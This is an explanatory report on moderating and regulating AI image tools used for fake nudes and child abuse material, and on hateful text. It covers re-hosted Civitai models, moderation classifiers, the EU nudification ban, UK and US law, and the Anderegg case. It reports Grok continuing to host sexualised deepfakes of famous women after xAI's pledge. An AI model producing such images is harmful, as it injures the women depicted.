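A host that only supplies a model as a file can remove the file or restrict who can download it. Civitai removed many such files in 2025, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports what happened next.

Early in May, Civitai indicated that pressure from payment processors would force it to change its content policy. Some users immediately began to organise an archive. Later that month, the site announced a ban on models made to imitate real people and gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, nearly all named after a female celebrity or a lesser-known internet personality.

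The archivists put more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face, sometimes using software that uploaded files in batches. They used titles such as "Test model", so a search for an actress's name would find nothing. Users had to look up the deleted Civitai page on a separate website, which linked to the copy.

404 Media used Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models to trace the copies. The list included a digital fingerprint of each file. Hugging Face could use such a list to block files that another host has banned, whatever their titles. This would catch only exact copies, because any change to a file changes its fingerprint.

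It was unclear whether the copies broke Hugging Face's rules. *Deepfakes on Demand* had described the policy as prohibiting models of identifiable people without their consent, but 404 Media found no explicit ban on imitating real people, only on sexual content made without consent. Under 404 Media's interpretation, a model that can produce both ordinary portraits and nudes is allowed until someone uses it to make a nude without the subject's consent. Two of the copied models imitated Vladimir Putin and might be used for satire.

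A week after 404 Media's report, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* identified dozens of models whose file names explicitly referred to pornography of particular celebrities. One produced sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. It had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, since before Civitai announced its ban. Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models. By 24 July 2025 the company had removed some but not others, and had not banned the few accounts that had uploaded much of the material. A spokeswoman said its team was always working to identify content that broke the rules and asked people to report what they found, but she did not say whether the company searched for such models itself.

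In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that Hugging Face also had tools for making fake nudes of sitting members of Congress and a leading judge.

Hugging Face has been just as hard to predict with language models that have had their safeguards removed. In October 2026 it took down one that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but it left up other models by the same person and similar ones by other people. It did not explain the difference to Stokel-Walker (2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Its policy prohibits models designed for hacking, and a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for that. This distinction is reasonable, but it does not explain why models openly advertised for attacks stayed up.

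### Displacement and reduction

About a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted turned up on Hugging Face, but that share doesn't measure how much the ban reduced their use. Both counts are minimums, and the archivists were still adding files when 404 Media published its report. They may also have saved the most popular models first, and anyone who had already downloaded a model kept it.

On the other hand, the copies were much harder to find. If the rescued models had accounted for a share *a* of all use before the ban, and a share *f* of their users found the copies, then the copies preserved

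*a* × *f*

of the earlier use. For example, if the rescued models had accounted for 60% of use and half their users found them, 30% would continue through the copies. Nobody seems to have measured either share, so the size of the reduction is unknown. It is probably real, because a casual visitor to Civitai who once only had to type an actress's name now has to learn that the archive exists.

The displacement also depended on a second large host, Hugging Face, accepting the files and being slow to remove them. If Hugging Face had acted quickly, the archivists would have needed another site with the same free storage and reliable downloads. A few accounts did much of the uploading, as 10a Labs also found with copies of language models, so banning those accounts and deleting their files would have removed a lot of material with little work.

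Removing finished images can leave the services that make them in place. A large deepfake pornography site closed in 2025, which Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counts as progress against the spread of fake nudes, but the generators were as well established as ever.

### What deployers do with accounts

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes how the company monitors its services, compares uploads with known abuse images and uses a classifier from the charity Thorn to look for new ones.

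In November 2026 OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT for people who try to find abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT explains the consequences, points the user to specialist help, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. After repeated violations, OpenAI may close the account or report the user to the authorities. The warning gives someone at an early stage a chance to stop. A person who downloads a model gets no such warning and has no account that can be closed.

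Careful moderation can be expensive. OpenAI applies its safety policies with a reasoning model, and *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* states that this reasoning used up to 16% of the company's total computing power in some recent launches. A volunteer who publishes a free demo is unlikely to pay for similar moderation, though a simple image filter costs far less.

xAI controls both Grok and X, yet it too left the searching to reporters. Months after the company promised to stop Grok from undressing real people, the chatbot's website still held sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. They disappeared in June 2026, shortly after journalists asked about them.

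### Detecting hateful posts

Content platforms have to find offensive posts among far more ordinary ones. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open language models could help with this on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Unlike most networks, Bluesky publishes its moderators' decisions.

The researchers gave seven models Bluesky's definitions of rudeness, intolerance and threats, and asked for a yes or no on each post. Three of the models were open and small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and four were closed, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers also judged some of the posts so that they could compare the models with several people.

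| Measure | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, the share of violating posts that the model caught | 81–97% | 72–98% |
| Specificity, the share of acceptable posts that it let through | 91–100% | 93–99% |

The open models did about as well as the closed ones. All seven models caught at least 95% of rude posts, but wrongly flagged 4 to 9% of acceptable ones. They almost never wrongly flagged a post as intolerant or threatening, though most missed considerably more of the posts that were. The human judges also disagreed about rudeness, with any two giving the same answer on 83 to 92% of posts.

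These rates make the models look somewhat better than they are, because Chou and colleagues calculated them only for posts on which the human judges agreed. They also counted a post as a "yes" if the model supplier's filter blocked it. In the test on threats, Microsoft's filter blocked between 255 and 324 posts sent to each of three closed models, so part of those models' scores comes from the filter. The study covered 3,306 posts, all in English and without pictures or links. It left out replies, where much harassment takes place.

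Still, a small forum could use an open model to moderate posts without sending them to another company. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose. It applies whatever written policy it is given, so a forum for abuse survivors and one for horror fiction could use it with different rules. It did slightly better than GPT-5 on one moderation test and slightly worse on another. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and costly to run.

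Speed is one reason to automate moderation. Bluesky's moderators added more than 80% of the labels in the study at least a day after the post appeared, by which time many readers may have seen it.

### Detecting abuse images

Platforms find known abuse images by hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with lists from organisations such as NCMEC and the IWF. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, NCMEC now also has a list for AI-generated material, and the IWF offers a matching service that small companies can set up with little technical skill. But matching cannot find an image that nobody has reported yet, and a generator can produce a new one every few seconds.

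Detecting new child abuse images requires a classifier, and Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways to build one. A developer can train it on real abuse images, which only a few organisations may lawfully hold, or combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age. The second method needs no illegal material, but it can miss an image if the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit.

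OpenAI released a classifier of the first kind on 16 November 2026. NCMEC had helped train and evaluate it on material from past cases. The classifier also estimates whether an image is AI-generated. Based on a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones.

Newsroom America also gives results from three companies that tried the classifier. Reviewers at fal, which runs image models for other businesses, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The first two figures cover only flagged cases, so they don't measure how much the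 classifier missed, and SafetyKit's figure doesn't measure false alarms.

OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for the classifier, a document that describes how developers built and tested a model. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point to a serious weakness shown in the card. The classifier's main signal detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported, so its miss rate was two and a half to four times as high. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with disclosing this. Other makers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether their tools are better or worse.

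### What precision means for a reviewer

Precision is the share of a classifier's flags that are correct. It determines how much a human reviewer has to look at, because finding one real violation takes, on average,

1 / precision

flagged items. At fal's 72%, a reviewer looks at about 1.4 images for each one that is abuse. When Amazon scanned its training data and 99.6% of the flags were false alarms, the figure was about 250.

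The same reading applies to OpenAI's 48%. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abuse. The new one would flag 520 and find the same 200. Precision would rise from 20% to 38%, and a reviewer would look at 2.6 images for each case of abuse found, instead of 5. Each false alarm is also bad for the person who uploaded the image, since a stranger may examine a family's photograph of a child in the bath.

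Precision depends on how common violations are, as with the writing assistant and the app with many abusers. The table applies one hypothetical classifier, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, to four situations. The first row uses Chou and colleagues' sample of 4.3 million English posts, in which Bluesky's moderators had applied the three labels only 261 times. The moderators surely missed many violations, so the second row assumes a much higher rate. The last two rows use the requests that AI Forensics logged.

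| Where the classifier runs | Share of items that are violations | Precision | Flags to review per violation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky, counting only posts its moderators labelled | 0.006% | 0.5% | 186 |
| A network where one post in 100 is a violation | 1% | 48% | 2.1 |
| Image-editing demos, requests that target a minor | 4.9% | 82% | 1.2 |
| Image-editing demos, requests to undress or sexualise someone | 61% | 99% | 1.01 |

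When a large social network searches every post for something rare, even a good classifier can produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle. Platforms therefore often wait for complaints, which narrow the search. On an image-editing demo like the ones AI Forensics set up, almost every flag would be correct, and the demo could block the request without paying anyone to review it. The audit found almost no filters on Hugging Face's Spaces, although they are among the places where a filter would do the most good with the fewest mistakes.

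Good classifiers have become easier to obtain. OpenAI offers its new classifier free to organisations it approves. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST, a non-profit, supplies free software for both tasks. A hobbyist running a single Space probably could not do this work, but Hugging Face could do it for every Space.

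### Which uses moderation reaches

Bouchaud and Semenzin observe that people who make fake nudes usually use cloud services rather than their own computers. If they are right, hosts and deployers could refuse most of these requests, even though users can download open models and run them themselves.

Some operators do not want to block offensive outputs. A service that sells fake nudes will not install a filter against them, and AI Forensics has found abusers building bots that make such images inside Telegram groups. Only the companies these operators depend on, such as model hosts, cloud providers and payment processors, can hinder them.

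The kind of moderation also affects whom it protects. Hosts can search for adapters that carry an actress's name, and Civitai's ban mostly concerned women with some public following. But in AI Forensics' week of requests, recognisable people were a small minority. Someone who wants to digitally undress a colleague can upload her photograph to a general image editor whose files don't contain her name. A filter on the editor could stop that request, but removing adapters would not.

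Moderation by hosts, deployers and content platforms does not affect people who already have a capable model at home and keep its outputs there or share them only privately.

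## What the law requires of developers, hosts and users

Criminal law applies even in a private home, where no host or platform can moderate, but someone has to discover the offence before anyone can enforce it. Lawmakers have therefore also put duties on the people who supply the tools and on the sites that carry the outputs. They wrote few of these rules with open models in mind, and several do not cover a model run at home.

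### The EU ban on nudification systems

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited practices, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, added two more. Parliament approved the regulation on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

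The first new prohibition concerns AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The second concerns systems that produce CSAM. A developer may not put either kind of system on the market or into service if one of two conditions holds:

1. Producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
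2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

General-purpose tools fall under the second condition. The developer of an image editor that could make fake nudes has to take precautions, but that capability alone does not make the editor illegal. The regulation's explanatory recitals list examples of precautions, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs, detecting abuse and providing a way to report misuse. Precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely.

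The EU has thus not chosen between moderation inside the model and moderation around it. But once a developer publishes the weights, only the precautions inside them are sure to stay in place. Much then depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. Retraining a model on thousands of pornographic pictures probably counts, while switching off a filter like the one supplied with Stable Diffusion probably doesn't. Attaching an adapter that somebody else trained is harder to classify, because making the adapter took some skill but using it takes very little, and the regulation doesn't settle the question.

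The developer of an open model also cannot correct misuse of copies that people already have. Under the recitals, corrections need only be reasonable given how the developer released the system, with open-source release mentioned as an example. A developer might comply by improving the next version or asking hosts to remove abusive adapters. The rule is realistic, but it leaves developers who gave up control with lighter duties after release, so regulators will have to examine closely what those developers did beforehand.

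The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures, so a caricature of a naked president remains lawful under the AI Act. It also does not cover realistic pictures in which the intimate parts stay hidden and nothing sexually explicit happens, so it does not apply to an app that puts a colleague in a bikini without her consent. A service intended for realistic intimate images of real people needs a reliable way to collect and prove their consent, which a company that works with adult performers could provide but a downloadable model cannot.

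According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day into the ban, though that is too early to judge enforcement.

### How the ban treats open weights

The AI Act exempts many AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that Article 5 prohibits, such as nudification apps. The Act also excuses developers of open general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. These developers must still publish a summary of their training data and follow a copyright policy, but neither duty limits what a model can produce.

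The Act's definitions leave larger gaps. The ban applies to AI systems, and under the Act's recitals a model is only a component, which becomes a system when someone adds other parts such as a user interface. A Hugging Face demo with a box for uploading photographs is clearly a system, but a file of weights or an adapter on its own may not be. Putting a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. That could cover a large company's free release, but perhaps not an adapter that a hobbyist shares for fun. The European Parliament and Council mentioned open-source releases, so they evidently expected the ban to cover some of them, but regulators and courts still have to decide which ones.

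The ban on using such systems applies to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home is therefore not breaking the AI Act, though they may be committing a crime under national law.

### British offences for people who make the tools

Since 29 June 2026, Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has prohibited making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool for use in creating fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. A court must decide whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was for that use. Calling a nudification app an art program therefore does not protect its seller. Defendants have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent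 of the person depicted. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on the offence.

This law covers one kind of private conduct, which is adapting a tool. It applies to a person who trains an adapter on a colleague's photographs to make nudes of her, even if they never share the adapter. Merely possessing such an adapter is not an offence under this provision.

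A separate provision of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers tools made or adapted to produce CSAM. It goes further by punishing possession as well as making and supply, with up to five years in prison. It applies to programs, services and any information in electronic form, so an adapter counts even if it is not a complete system. The government had not brought the provision into force by August 2026. Once in force, it will apply to a person who keeps such an adapter on a home computer, even if they have never run it.

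Making or possessing AI-generated CSAM was already illegal in Britain, but having a model tuned to produce it was not. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the IWF found a web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse. The factsheet also says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, since it targets people who optimise models for abuse. An ordinary image model therefore stays lawful even if it can produce abuse images. The EU ban is stricter for its developer, who may have to show that the safeguards were adequate.

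Developers can't show this without testing, and testing may itself be illegal if it produces abuse images. The British Act lets the government authorise organisations to hold CSAM generators for purposes such as testing. The British government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says that organisations will also be able to check models' protections against NCII. The EU ban allows tests for CSAM where national law provides a defence for them.

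### Removal duties for hosts and platforms

The main American law on fake intimate images is the Take It Down Act of 2025. Since May 2026 it has required platforms that mainly carry users' content to remove nonconsensual intimate images (NCII), including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces these duties, which do not apply to email.

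The Act covers images and videos, not the models that make them. A woman who finds an adapter that generates her face on a model-sharing site could use the Act to have sexual example images removed from the page, but not the adapter itself. The Act also does not affect models people run at home or pictures they keep there.

Britain has also passed a 48-hour removal duty, with personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. Both British offences for toolmakers exempt a host that did not know what a user had uploaded and removed it promptly once it knew. This gives hosts a good reason to answer complaints but little reason to search for abusive models themselves. A host that ran the new checks on adapters' weights would learn of more illegal files and have to remove them to keep its exemption.

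The EU's Digital Services Act works in a similar way. A host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it acts quickly when it learns of any. It must let users report such content and must explain its decisions to remove material. EU countries cannot require hosts to monitor everything they store. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce the wider risks their services create.

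The Digital Services Act defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or through an activity it relates to, so the term could include a program as well as a picture. The AI Act's new ban may therefore strengthen the Digital Services Act. Before the ban, a nudification demo broke Hugging Face's rules, but it was less clear that the program itself was illegal. A complaint about such a demo should now give the host notice of a prohibited AI system. Whether a complaint about an adapter hosted on its own would do the same depends on unsettled definitions in the AI Act.

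The French referral of Hugging Face went to authorities with different roles. The European Commission directly supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, and the media regulator, Arcom, coordinates enforcement of that law in France. The police portal, Pharos, collects reports of illegal content. The referral is a request for these authorities to decide whether Hugging Face has broken the law. Like Senator Hassan's letter, it does not itself oblige the company to do anything. The new ban gives the authorities a clearer rule to apply to demos that remain online, though not necessarily to model files.

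### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 may block victims' lawsuits against a host or an AI company. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection does not cover information the service helped to create or develop, and it does not block federal criminal charges.

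If a chatbot writes a false and degrading story about a real woman, the company can argue that the user asked for the story and that the model learned from other people's writing. The woman can reply that the company's model, not the user or those writers, composed the sentences. Her argument seems stronger. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion during the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*, and so have Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the politicians who wrote Section 230, but none of these remarks binds a court.

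A site that only stores a model has a better claim to protection, because someone else supplied the file. If the site also runs the model and returns a picture, a victim can argue that the site helped create it. The law may therefore favour hosts that only distribute files, although only hosts that run models can see and filter what users request. A host does not lose its protection by removing material in good faith.

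If courts decide that hosts are immune, a victim may be unable to sue the party that could have prevented the harm most easily. She could still sue the person who made the image, if she can identify them. Section 230 does not protect that person, because they created the image.

### Making an intimate image and sharing it

Laws on fake nudes differ most in how they treat an image that its maker never shares. The table compares three sets of rules for images of adults:

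| Rule | Making an image at home and keeping it | Sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, Sexual Offences Act 2003 as amended | A crime without the person's consent | A crime without the person's consent |
| EU Directive 2024/1385, which member states must put into national law by June 2027 | No duty on member states to punish it | A crime if it makes the material accessible to the public and is likely to cause serious harm |
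| United States, Take It Down Act | Not covered | A federal crime to publish it online, subject to conditions such as intended or actual harm |

The English offence of making such an image took effect on 6 February 2026, according to the British online safety charity SWGfL. It also covers asking someone else to make one. Scotland and Northern Ireland had no equivalent, although both governments were considering one. The English offence applies in full to someone running an open model at home, but the police need a reason to examine the computer.

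The EU directive also requires member states to punish anyone who threatens to publish such material to coerce the person in it, even if the blackmailer never publishes it. Individual countries and American states can go further than these minimum rules.

### *United States v. Anderegg*

Most countries punish possession of CSAM as well as distribution, but an American case has shown that the rule has an exception when the images depict no real child. The opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), concerns a Wisconsin software engineer who allegedly used Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make realistic sexual images of children. Prosecutors say he added components that let the program depict genitals. In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram account, later linked to him, that had sent such images to a minor.

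The government charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the others. On 25 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld that decision. It relied on a line of Supreme Court cases:

| Case | Material | Decision |
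|---|---|---|
| *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) | Obscene films | A state cannot punish someone merely for possessing them at home |
| *New York v. Ferber* (1982) | Sexual images of real children | A state can ban their distribution, whether or not they are obscene |
| *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) | Sexual images of real children | A state can punish possession even at home |
| *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) | Sexual images made without real children | Congress cannot ban them if they are not obscene |

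Obscenity is a narrow legal category covering material that appeals to a prurient interest, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In 2003 Congress banned obscene images of minors, including minors who do not exist. Anderegg allegedly had obscene images in his home that depicted no real child, so the court had to decide whether *Stanley* or *Osborne* applied.

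The court applied *Stanley* rather than *Osborne*, because *Osborne* rested on the harm to the children in the pictures. The government argued that offenders could use artificial images to groom children, that such images normalised abuse, that banning them would shrink the market for real ones, and that investigators could no longer tell artificial images from real ones. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all four in 2002. That decision left room for stronger evidence of a direct link to abuse, but the government had not supplied any. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

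They followed the precedent with misgivings. Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance, because image generators had improved so much since 2002. They also raised an argument that the government had not made. Researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major training dataset, so demand for artificial images might increase demand for real ones to train on. If so, the reasoning of *Osborne* could apply to artificial images.

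The ruling is narrow. It concerns only possession at home, and the government conceded that the images neither depicted a real child nor could be linked to one. A picture that an AI tool has made from a photograph of a real child is different, since the Supreme Court noted in 2002 that such pictures affect the interests of real children. The charge of producing the images also stands, and the appeals court did not decide whether someone can be punished for making at home what they may lawfully keep there. That question may matter more than the possession ruling for users of open models, who normally both make and keep the images.

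European law has a partial parallel in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which lets member states choose whether to punish someone who makes realistic images of invented children and keeps them solely for private use. This option applies only if the maker used no abuse material of real children and there is no risk that the images will spread. It is unclear whether images from a model trained on abuse material would meet the first condition. British law has no such exception for images kept for private use.

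### Do penalties for sharing push people into private use?

A law against sharing an image may lead some people to keep it to themselves, and a law against making one may lead some to use a model that nobody else can observe. There is little direct evidence of how many people respond in these ways.

The IWF found that offenders prefer open models because they work offline, which suggests that some people consider the risk of detection when they choose a tool. But possessing CSAM is already a crime in Britain, so its makers would have reason to hide even if sharing it carried no extra penalty. Bouchaud and Semenzin observed that makers of fake nudes of adults, by contrast, mostly use cloud services, where a company could log their requests. Many may not fear prosecution, or may find these services easier.

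Counting images on the web can't settle the question either. Suppose people in one country post 1,000 fake nudes in the year before a law against sharing and 600 in the year after. They may have made fewer images, or they may have made just as many and kept more of them private. Researchers would have to survey people anonymously before and after a change in the law, with separate questions about making and sharing. England and Scotland would be a useful comparison, because only England made creating these images a crime in February 2026.

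Even if all 400 images existed on private computers, the law would have achieved something, because a victim suffers less from a hidden picture than from one her colleagues have seen, although the file could still leak. The shift to private use therefore limits what penalties for sharing can be expected to achieve, but it does not justify abolishing them.

### Hateful text and one set of weights

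Most hateful text is lawful in the United States because the First Amendment has no general exception for it. The government can punish serious threats of violence and, under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Racist insults and Holocaust denial usually fall into neither category. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court confirmed that the government cannot suppress speech merely because it demeans people for their race or religion.

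European law gives more weight to protecting people targeted by such speech. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that are necessary to protect the rights of others. An EU decision of 2008 requires member states to criminalise some public denial of genocide, as well as public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. In Germany, incitement to hatred can lead to five years in prison, and displaying Nazi symbols is a crime, with exceptions for purposes such as art, research and teaching.

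A developer that releases one set of weights worldwide cannot make the model follow both legal systems. If the model refuses whatever is illegal in Germany, Americans lose help with speech their constitution protects, and German teachers lose material that the exceptions allow them to use. If it refuses whatever is illegal anywhere, it will also withhold criticism of the Thai king from users in Australia, as Gemini did.

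The European offences also depend on what people do with a text and where they do it, and a model's weights don't contain that information. A German who generates a racist speech and shows it to nobody has not publicly incited anyone, but posting the same speech could be a crime. A deployer can set different rules for users in different countries, and a platform can block a post in Germany while leaving it up in the United States. The law on hateful text therefore fits moderation by deployers and platforms much better than limits in the weights.

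American developers may train their models to refuse racist jokes, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A US law requiring them to do so would probably be unconstitutional. The EU has more legal freedom to impose such a requirement, but the prohibitions it added to the AI Act in 2026 cover intimate images and child sexual abuse material, not hateful text.
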